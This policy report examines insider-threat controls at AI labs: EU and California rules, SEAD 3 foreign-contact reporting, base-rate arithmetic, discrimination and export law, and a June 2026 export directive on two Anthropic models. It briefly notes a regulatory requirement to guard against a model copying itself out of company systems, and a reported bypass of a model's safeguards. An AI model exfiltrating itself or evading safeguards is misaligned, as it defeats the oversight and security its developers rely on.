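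### What existing rules require

Two sets of rules already touch on insiders at the largest labs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains both as they stood in January 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps companies can take to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement by the European Commission starts in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen.

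Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker the signatory intends to stop. The goal must cover insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Measure 6.2 requires the signatory to implement security measures appropriate to that goal. Neither measure requires a signed access agreement or tiers of staff. Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats and would contain any more specific duties.

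The Code's minimum may conflict with Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The company can argue that it does defend against insiders who have no way to access the weights. A regulator could reply that this leaves out the insiders who matter most. If the regulator's reading prevailed, vetting and access agreements would be natural ways to cover those insiders, since it is hard to protect against people with legitimate access through technical controls alone.

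California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its stricter requirements apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The developer must follow its framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

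Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 leaves staff terms to the developer, and its security clause doesn't require a tiered agreement. But if a lab put one in its framework and failed to apply it, the state could fine the lab under SB 53, though not an employee who broke the agreement. Because each specific promise adds a way to break the law, labs have a reason to describe personnel measures in general terms or leave them out.

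Where a lab publishes a promise therefore affects whether it is legally binding. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 covers how it protects weights, and its Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate, voluntary document. Adding a new staff duty to the compliance framework would bind the company under state law, but adding it to the voluntary policy would not by itself.

Both sets of rules focus on models and their weights. SB 53's security clause wouldn't cover a researcher who takes a memorised training recipe to a competitor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks, so labs may have to disclose more about how they guard against their own staff.

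## What must be reported under a foreign contact rule, and does reporting work?

The SL5 Standard requires staff to report foreign contacts from SenL-3 upwards, but it doesn't define a foreign contact. A lab looking for a definition would probably start with *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017), a rule from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It applies to people with access to classified information and to holders of "sensitive positions", who could do serious harm to national security even without that access. Many work for private companies. On its page *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees defence contractors, counts more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities.

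### What counts as a contact

SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. A neighbour with a green card counts, but a friend with both US and French citizenship doesn't. Outside their official duties, people must report:

- any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service or terrorist group, even if it happens once;
- a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact";
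- any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information.

A friendship that exists only online counts the same as one in person. Limited or casual public contact is exempt. After the first report, an update is needed only if the relationship changes significantly. The report is due before the contact or as soon as possible afterwards, with no deadline in days.

The clause on personal information has caused the most trouble because SEAD 3 doesn't define "personal information". ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) noted that the clause could cover paying a foreign vendor by credit card or chatting about families at a bed and breakfast. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's fact sheet *Self-Reporting* (2021) was hardly narrower, since it included anyone who could have details about your life.

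In August 2021, the agency's *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* gave contractors a much narrower test. An exchange of personal information is reportable only if the employee knows the person's name and nationality, the contact recurs or is likely to, and the employee has shared something they wouldn't willingly make public. Contact solely through work is exempt unless affection or obligation develops. The State Department went further and dropped the requirement to report exchanges of personal information, as Jones explains in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*. The same acquaintance can therefore be reportable at a defence contractor but not at an embassy.

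The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees* applies the rule to everyday cases. Staff don't have to ask people at conferences about their citizenship, and they wouldn't normally report a single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners. They should report either encounter if the other person tries to get sensitive information.

### What higher access adds

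SEAD 3 has tiers of its own, and the higher ones cover more of a person's private life.

| Access | Foreign ties to report | Other matters to report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone covered | Contacts and personal travel | Worrying behaviour by other covered people, such as unexplained wealth |
| Secret or Confidential | Also foreign citizenship and foreign passports | Also attempts to extract protected information, arrests, bankruptcy and seriously overdue debts |
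| Top Secret | Also foreign business, bank accounts and property, voting in foreign elections, and adopting a non-US child | Also marriage, cohabitants, foreign roommates after 30 days, and windfalls of $10,000 or more |

A cohabitant is someone of any nationality who shares a home and a bond such as affection with the person reporting, so a roommate who only splits the rent doesn't count. Yet even the official answers to employees' questions call foreign roommates cohabitants and tell staff to report them, without mentioning the 30 days or the level of access. Lab employees would probably find such rules at least as confusing.

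A report on a continuing relationship, which can be filed without the foreign national's knowledge, gives that person's name, citizenship and occupation, and describes how often they and the staff member are in touch. Northrop Grumman's *Foreign Travel/Contact Reporting*, a defence company's form, also requires the person's country of birth and asks for their address and phone number if known.

### Travel

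Under SEAD 3, anyone planning a personal trip abroad must submit an itinerary and get approval before leaving. Their agency can require a security briefing first, and it can refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk if it can't reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or of classified information. It can also waive prior approval under set conditions, such as for staff posted overseas who cross a border every week.

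Trips to US territories such as Puerto Rico and Guam don't count as foreign travel. Travellers have five business days after returning to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico, or a change of itinerary. In an emergency, they should at least tell a supervisor before leaving, then file the full report by the same deadline.

The Defense Department can consider a contractor employee's trip approved without anyone having to judge whether the person should go. *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a briefing for contractors by Exum and McEllen, lists the steps required for approval. The employee notifies the company and submits an itinerary. The company reports the trip and passes on official safety advice. If the destination appears in the US intelligence community's threat assessment, the company also arranges a briefing with a government counterintelligence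 agent.

This is close to the travel notification that the SL5 Standard introduces at SenL-4, and a lab could copy most of it. The lab would have to find its own briefers or ask the government for some. It should also expect a lot of paperwork. The Defense Department gave contractors an extra year, until August 2022, to start reporting travel while it built a tool for uploading trips in bulk.

### One man's reports, from disclosure to decision

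The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (2024) describes a contractor's employee who reported a great deal and still lost his case. In February 2018, while he held a Top Secret clearance, a Chinese woman contacted him through a dating site and asked who he worked for. On their second date, she told him she was in the United States illegally. He reported this to his company's security officer, who warned him he would probably lose his job if he kept seeing her. She then claimed she had been joking and showed him a residence card.

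He kept reporting while they continued to date. In October, FBI agents came to his workplace, and over the next two months he reported about 40 warning signs to them, including emails from her containing malicious software. The agents advised him to end the relationship, which he did in December. He then moved to another state and changed employers.

In April 2019 she got back in touch and told him she wanted to have a baby with him. He flew to see her without telling the FBI or his new employer. When she moved in with him in May, he reported it but left out his earlier suspicions. They married in June. In August he told the company he believed his wife was a spy. FBI agents came again and barred him from his workspace, and the company dismissed him shortly afterwards.

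He disclosed everything to his next employer in April 2021. Government agents interviewed him over about three days. The company's security officer drew up a plan for managing the risk, found that he complied with it fully, and recommended him for a clearance. But the Defense Department set out its objections in April 2023, a judge ruled against him in July 2024, and the appeal board upheld her decision that September. His failure to report in April 2019 counted heavily against him. He argued that he had already reported the woman in 2018, but the board held that telling one employer did not relieve him of his duty to tell the next.

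His reports did bring in investigators, as intended. But the final decision came more than three years after his full disclosure, and he had lost a job within weeks of reporting his wife. He had also concealed things by then, but colleagues who knew only the outline could easily have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet. Even with 40 warning signs on record, an outsider can't tell whether the system exposed a spy. The FBI agents never confirmed whether they thought his wife was one, and he conceded at the hearing that he might have exaggerated.

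At Harrow, the invented lab, a report would go through fewer steps. Ewa tells the security team about her former classmate abroad. The team asks what the classmate does and whether the two of them discuss her work. It then records that it has no concern, gives her advice, or restricts her access while it finds out more. Harrow has no FBI agents or judges, so it needs to decide in advance who can restrict her access and who hears her appeal.

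### Where many of the staff are foreign

SEAD 3 is largely written for Americans, because only US citizens can get a security clearance (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*). AI labs employ many people who aren't US citizens. If a lab copied SEAD 3's definition of a foreign national, a French researcher would have to report her parents, her brother and most of her old friends, while an American colleague might have nobody to report. Defining "foreign" relative to each employee's own nationality would be worse, because the French researcher would have to report her American friends but not a French intelligence officer she took for an ordinary acquaintance.

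A more workable approach would be to record close family once, when the person joins, and then ask only about significant changes. The SL5 Standard's disclosure form could collect the first list.

The broadest possible rule would cover every foreign contact. Suppose Harrow has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are researchers who each attend two conferences a year and talk to 15 foreign nationals at each. Conferences alone would generate 6,000 reports a year, or about 24 every working day. Staff would also have to report foreign relatives, co-authors, landlords and colleagues, so a report of a real approach by a foreign intelligence service would be one among more than 6,000.

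Broad or confusing rules also lead loyal people to commit violations. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2007) complained that the State Department's contradictory contact rules had tripped up "hundreds of loyal Foreign Service members" and damaged their careers. That number is a critic's estimate, but having two sets of rules for the same relationship could lead people with nothing to hide to break them.

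### Narrower designs

A lab could limit reports to close relationships, to contacts from certain countries, or to unusual requests and recruitment offers. Ewa would report different people under each rule.

| Ewa's contact | Any foreign contact | Close relationships | Listed countries | Unusual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former classmate abroad who is a close friend | Report | Report | Only if the country is listed | No |
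| A Canadian co-author she knows only through work | Report | No | Only if Canada is listed | No |
| A foreign stranger she chats to at a conference | Report | No | Only if the country is listed | No |
| An American who offers her $2,000 for a call about training methods | No | No | No | Report |

A rule limited to close relationships is the most similar to SEAD 3 and produces few reports. Its weakness for AI is that it exempts work contacts. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists meeting someone with shared interests at a professional conference as one example of how foreign services target people. Researchers have their most valuable conversations with other researchers, and algorithmic insights can leak without any affection or obligation between them.

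Requiring reports only on contacts from listed countries is simple but easy to get round, since foreign intelligence services also operate in friendly countries. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *New Contact Reporting Requirements* (2022), State Department staff used to file contact reports on people from countries with "critical threat" posts, but could wait until their next background check to report close ties to other foreigners. Since January 2022, they have had to report new relationships promptly, whatever the country. The department kept the list for personal travel, while the other foreign affairs agencies required reports on trips to every country.

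This split seems sensible because the danger of a trip depends a good deal on the destination, whereas a friend's nationality is weak evidence of what the friend wants. Walsh and colleagues stress that even the government has no blacklist of countries for clearances. A private lab that singled out nationalities would also have problems under discrimination law.

The unusual-request rule has the advantage of covering approaches from people of any nationality. US contractors already have a similar duty under a regulation Jones cites, which makes them report efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to elicit information. The rule would cover the American with $2,000, who might be working for a foreign state or a domestic competitor. But it depends on Ewa recognising the approach as suspicious, and a skilled recruiter would start with something that looks innocent.

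For SenL-3, a lab would do best to require reports of both close personal relationships and unusual requests, and to use country lists only to decide who gets a briefing before a trip. Ewa would then report two of the four people in the table.

### Do people report?

The best numbers come from *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department. The study compared events that should have produced a security report, such as criminal investigations, arrests and positive drug tests, with entries in the department's personnel security system. The events came from five official data sources covering 2014 to 2017. Between 65% and 99% had no matching entry, depending on the type of event and how strict the matching was. For positive drug tests, the range was 91% to 98%.

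These figures cover the whole chain of reporting, so an employee may have reported an event to a commander who never entered it in the system. Most of the period also predates SEAD 3. More importantly for a lab, the study doesn't measure foreign contacts, because the department has no independent record of who has a foreign friend or roommate. People may be more willing to report a friendship than a failed drug test, so the percentages don't carry over. But if a large bureaucracy misses most events already in its own databases, it would be optimistic to expect complete reports on private relationships.

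*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) helps to explain why security concerns go unreported. It draws on interviews with security and personnel managers in 20 government agencies, and on focus groups with supervisors and employees. Precise data were lacking, but managers estimated that people most often reported themselves, while supervisors made few reports and coworkers even fewer. Staff didn't object to reporting serious security breaches, but they hesitated to report personal problems, where they couldn't see the connection with national security. Many were also confused about what the rules required. These findings favour a short list of specific events that staff must report over a general duty to report anything suspicious.

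The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has checked contractors' compliance with SEAD 3 since March 2022, but Exum and McEllen describe this as a review of the company's written procedures. A company with excellent procedures could therefore pass even if its staff reported almost nothing.

### What espionage cases can and can't tell a lab

Foreign ties are more common among known spies than chance would predict. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising a Defense Department study of Americans who spied against their country, notes that those since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign connections. Even so, 65% were born in the United States, and two thirds had volunteered. A volunteer may have no approach to report, and someone who has sought out a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to report the contact.

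The Cato Institute counted 1,485 people identified as having spied against the government or private organisations on US soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born. The institute puts the annual chance of being an identified spy at about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born people. The foreign-born rate is about six times higher, but both are tiny. Lab staff are presumably much more attractive targets than the average resident, and the count leaves out undetected spies.

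Data like these can't show whether contact reporting works. Someone who reports an approach and then breaks off contact never appears in a list of spies, and neither does someone the rule deterred from the start. Researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without the rule, and they would need an enormous number of them because spies are so rare.

The FBI's October 2026 arrest of a Saudi employee at OpenAI, over an alleged attempt to record sensitive conversations, is also hard to interpret. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's report that prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage and that the government had not disclosed whether he was acting alone. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said companies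 need tighter controls on what staff can access. Unlike a contact rule, those controls would help even if an insider had no foreign handler.

Labs nevertheless treat foreign espionage as a serious threat. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

### Twenty false alarms for each recruit

Suppose a foreign service has recruited one of Harrow's 1,000 staff. Harrow reviews everyone's contact and travel reports, and its review is very good, flagging a recruit 80% of the time and an innocent person only 2% of the time. On average, it will flag about 20 of the 999 innocent staff and 0.8 recruits. The chance that a flagged person is the recruit is therefore 0.8 divided by 20.8, or about 4%.

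| Version of the review | False alarms | Recruits flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 0.8 | 4% |
| It flags every recruit | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| It flags only 0.2% of innocent staff | 2 | 0.8 | 29% |
| It covers only 50 people, including the recruit | 1 | 0.8 | 45% |
| The recruit hides the contact three times out of four | 20 | 0.2 | 1% |

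Cutting false alarms and limiting the review to people with the most access both help a great deal, provided in the second case that the recruit is among them. Making the review more sensitive barely helps. The benefit of limiting the review is a better argument for tiers than sparing junior staff from intrusive questions. The last row is probably the most realistic, since a recruit has strong reason to leave the contact out.

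Sorting staff by birthplace would help much less. If half of Harrow's staff were foreign-born and the Cato Institute's ratio held there, reviewing only that half would raise the chance that a reviewed employee was a recruit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 580. Harrow would miss one recruit in seven and put 500 people under suspicion.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what Harrow does after a flag. Half-hour conversations with 20 innocent people take about ten hours in total, which is little time to spend for a decent chance of finding a spy. But if Harrow suspends access after each flag, those 20 people have to stop their work, and staff will learn to report as little as possible.

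### Reports that never catch a spy

Supporters of contact reporting can reply that the arithmetic covers only detection, and that much of the rule's value comes from its other effects. It may deter some people from starting a risky relationship or make a recruiter's job harder. It also gives an employee under pressure someone to turn to. An employee whose relatives abroad have been threatened, for example, may well need help more than scrutiny. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's briefing describes prompt reporting as a way to get support before a situation escalates.

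Deterrence is as hard to observe as detection. Reporting could plausibly benefit people under pressure, but only if they expect help. An employee whose security officer begins by telling him he will probably lose his job, as in the 2018 case, learns not to report the next development. But Jones points out that under the government's clearance criteria, prompt reporting of foreign contacts counts in a person's favour, while failure to report counts against them separately from the relationship itself. A lab could adopt the same principle and promise that nobody will lose pay or position merely for reporting a contact.

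The easiest benefit to document is that an employer can act on concealment alone. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a contractor had dismissed an employee in July 2021 for repeatedly travelling abroad without reporting it and for giving investigators false information about the travel. He had gone to Afghanistan to work for another contractor while on leave, and maintained that he thought this was official travel.

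The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 20-02585* (2023) had a milder outcome at work. A contractor's employee had met a Chinese woman through a dating site, and a friend of hers who was worried about the relationship sent his company the messages the two had exchanged. He first told the company's investigators that he had no foreign contacts. When they reminded him to be honest, he admitted he had had lunch with her. They later found receipts in his desk for money he had sent to another woman, who was in the Philippines. The company gave him a written warning and reported him to the Defense Department, which refused him a clearance, but he kept his job.

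The company learned of the contact from an outsider's tip, not its reporting system, so the rule became useful only after the employee had broken it. He argued that a security manager had told him to report only "close and continuing" contacts. This defence failed because the advice had concerned his amateur radio hobby, and he had never mentioned the dating sites. A vaguer rule would give a dishonest employee a better excuse and make it harder for a lab to distinguish him from an honest one who had misunderstood.

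## Can a private lab lawfully ask about foreign ties?

In the United States, a private lab can generally ask its staff whom they know abroad. The legal risk comes mostly from asking only some staff, or from treating people worse because of their citizenship or origins. A foreign contact rule carries more of this risk than the other duties in an access agreement, because staff from abroad tend to have more foreign contacts.

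### Citizenship and national origin

US law treats citizenship and national origin as separate grounds of discrimination. Citizenship is a legal status that a person can change. National origin is roughly the country a person or their ancestors came from, and it stays the same after naturalisation.

*Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code, bars employers with more than three employees from dismissing or refusing to hire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals include US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum. Green card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and people on ordinary work visas never have it. The general ban also covers recruitment for a fee, but it doesn't mention promotion or access to sensitive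 systems.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects national origin more broadly. It covers the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", which for an AI researcher would plausibly include access to the lab's best model. An employee can win by showing that national origin was one motive among several. A neutral rule can also be unlawful if it disadvantages people of one national origin more than others and the employer can't show that the rule is job related and consistent with business necessity. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII bans citizenship discrimination only when its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

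Suppose Harrow, the invented lab, advertises a custodian's job and decides to consider only US citizens. Mei, who grew up in China and recently got a green card, and Anders, a Dane on a work visa, both apply. Harrow would probably breach section 1324b by rejecting Mei but not by rejecting Anders. If its main worry was Chinese espionage, the law would probably protect the applicant it was more worried about. Anders might still have a claim under section 1981 of Title 42, a civil rights law from 1866 that some federal courts apply to discrimination against non-citizens.

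If Harrow hired Mei but kept her away from the weights because she came from China, her claim would fall under Title VII.

### Why a lab's own policy isn't enough

Both statutes have exceptions for security, but they mostly apply only where a government has imposed the requirement. Under section 1324b, an employer may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the Attorney General finds it essential for doing business with the government. Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who doesn't meet a requirement of a security programme set up under a statute or executive order. A lab with a classified contract can therefore turn away people who can't get the necessary clearance.

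A lab that adopts the SL5 Standard by choice is under no such requirement, however good its reasons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a lab might write a citizens-only rule into its framework and argue that state law requires the rule. That argument looks weak, because the lab would have chosen the rule itself.

Title VII also has an exception for jobs in which national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Courts read this exception narrowly, and a lab would struggle to show that only people of certain national origins could guard a server. Section 1324b lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but candidates for a specialised research job are seldom equally qualified.

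### Employers that misread export law

The closest precedents involve employers, many of them in defence and aerospace, that turned away non-citizens because they thought export controls required it. Two sets of US export controls restrict who may see sensitive technology. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover commercial technology, including technology with military uses.

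Neither set of US export control rules contains any hiring requirements, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Both let "US persons" work with controlled technology without a licence, and that term includes green card holders, refugees and people with asylum. The department advises employers to check citizenship only for jobs that involve controlled technology, to explain why they are asking, and to keep the check separate from the form that proves permission to work. In earlier answers for employers, the Justice Department (2019) said that jobs that legally require a particular citizenship are rare.

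Several companies have paid penalties over limiting jobs by citizenship or immigration status. *Hiring U.S. Citizens Only For ITAR Compliance* (Ring and Khalid, 2018) describes how the law firm Clifford Chance read ITAR too strictly when it staffed a review of controlled documents. Honda Aircraft advertised jobs for citizens and permanent residents only, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*. The penalties in these two cases and a third, against Setpoint Systems, ranged from $17,457 to $132,000, according to Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024). Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $37,008 in 2021 after it allegedly restricted 12 mechanics' jobs to citizens.

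General Motors paid more, $365,000 in April 2023, after the Justice Department found that it had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. A company can therefore be penalised for the documents it demands, even if it is willing to hire the person.

These sums would hardly deter a leading lab, but under section 1324b a judge can also order an employer to hire an applicant it rejected.

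The government's priorities have changed since those settlements. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it wrongly cited export law to avoid hiring refugees and people with asylum. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* reports that a judge dismissed the case in February 2025 at the department's request, and that the department can't bring it again. The department now concentrates on employers that favour visa holders over US workers. Its *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*, from April 2026, announced the ninth such settlement since 2025.

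A lab that excluded foreign applicants would probably face less risk from the federal government now than in 2023. But the statute still lets rejected applicants who allege knowing discrimination go to an administrative judge themselves if the department doesn't file a complaint within 120 days.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law sometimes requires a lab to treat staff differently. Under the EAR, a lab that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee at its US office is making a "deemed export" to that employee's country, and may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to naturalised citizens or US permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For people with ties to several other countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally determines which country counts, so an engineer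 born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian.

SEAD 3, the reporting rule for cleared staff, uses a much wider definition of "foreign" that includes green card holders. A lab that copied it might restrict people who need no export licence and whom section 1324b protects.

Even if a model itself is not export-controlled, some of its answers may be controlled technology, as Just Security argues. A lab that tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon could release controlled information to the employee who runs the test. In other industries, firms manage such risks with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel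 screening, training and self-evaluation. Most companies log who opened which file, but a lab would also have to log staff prompts to its internal models and the responses, because a model can produce controlled information on demand.

Some staff will need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Some exceptions spare nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse their applications. Just Security suggests keeping such staff out of certain weapons-related tests instead of cutting off all their access to models.

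Covington explains that an employer that doesn't want to deal with licences may also lawfully decide in advance never to apply for one, say so in the job advertisement, and reject anyone who would need one. The reason for the rejection must be the need for a licence, not the person's citizenship. Harrow could then decline Anders for work with controlled technology, but it would still have to consider Mei.

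### The "substantive contacts" test

Section 126.18 of ITAR offers a way to assess a person's ties as well as their nationality. The State Department created it in May 2011 for foreign companies that receive US defence technology and employ people of other nationalities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls*, such a company can satisfy its screening requirement either by requiring employees to hold a security clearance from the company's own government or by screening them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries.

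The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists what these contacts include:

- regular travel to a restricted country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from there;
- a residence there;
- a salary or other continuing payments from there;
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion, meaning that technology could end up with someone who shouldn't have it.

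An employee's nationality alone does not bar access, but the company must presume a risk of diversion if the employee has substantive contacts with people from certain listed countries.

This is better than a nationality rule, since it would catch a Dane on a restricted country's payroll and could clear someone who left that country as a child. Nationality still affects the decision, however, because contact with a country's nationals is on the list, and a researcher who grew up there will usually be in touch with parents there. Under State Department guidance (2011), the risk from a relative depends on what the relative does and whether that activity creates a risk of diversion. The most worrying friendships are those with people who trade defence goods for profit or work for front companies.

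The test is also hard to apply consistently. In its answers to companies' questions, the State Department calls it a discretionary standard and offers to advise on uncertain cases as a last resort. A US lab can ask the test's questions, but section 126.18 would not protect it legally, because the section governs the employees of foreign recipients. If the lab's version of the test led it to restrict mostly staff of Chinese origin, it would have to defend the results under Title VII.

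### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to two AI models as an export. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few partners working on cyber defence. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

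On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

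Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) warned that developing frontier models could become illegal if the rule became general policy, because all the major labs rely on foreign staff.

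Lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the authority to issue the directive. The department often sends companies private letters that require licences for dealings with particular buyers, especially in the chip trade with China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown says the department had long advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

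In a letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

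On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

While the letter was in force, Anthropic could cite a government order if it treated foreign staff differently. Now that Lutnick has withdrawn it, a lab that kept foreign staff away from similar models would again be acting on its own policy. Commerce could still send another letter about a different model, and a lab that already knew which staff were US persons could then cut off only the people it had to. But collecting that information from everyone would go against the Justice Department's advice. A lab would do better to collect it only for jobs with access to the models and information most likely to face controls.

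### Exclude foreign nationals, or vet individuals?

Some officials wanted a permanent version of the June restriction. Just Security cites a report in The Information that members of the administration had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

The case for excluding staff by citizenship depends on how little a private company can find out. A foreign government can threaten a researcher's parents without the lab being able to discover it, and even someone with a spotless record might give in. Under a citizenship rule, the lab doesn't have to judge anyone's character, and an auditor can easily check whether it follows the rule. RAND's level 5 uses a similar limit for some insights.

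But citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to foreign pressure. A naturalised American with parents in China can face the same threat as a Chinese citizen, while a citizenship rule would exclude a Dane whose family is in no danger. The rule would also miss the many spies who were born in the United States and volunteered.

The other main objection is the loss of talent. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Seventy-two percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

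These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many foreign-born researchers have become US citizens or have green cards, and some foreign-educated ones are Americans who studied abroad. No lab publishes its own numbers. Still, even a much smaller share would include people a lab could hardly replace, and China actively recruits top researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country.

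Just Security prefers to vet individuals, with stricter checks for those with more access. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about substantive contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face vetting closer to a government investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring.

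The talent argument is much stronger for researchers than for custodians. A lab needs few custodians, and they don't have to be among the world's best scientists, so a citizens-only rule at SenL-5 would do it little harm. At SenL-3 or SenL-4, the same rule could remove a large part of a research team. Vetting therefore looks like the better choice for researchers. Any rule excluding foreign nationals from custodian jobs should come from the government, because that would give labs the legal basis they now lack.

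### Background checks and personal data

Vetting also raises legal problems, especially in California. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a person. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report.

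Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage at the 2430 Group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He objected to candidates seeing counterintelligence assessments. A spy who read one could learn what the investigators had missed. But the right to a copy also protects innocent people. For example, a researcher whom an investigator has confused with someone of the same name might otherwise never learn why she lost her access.

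Just Security proposes that Congress override only the procedural parts of ICRAA, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive checks, keep the findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. That would keep secrets from a spy, but a wrongly identified researcher would have nobody at the lab who could explain the decision.

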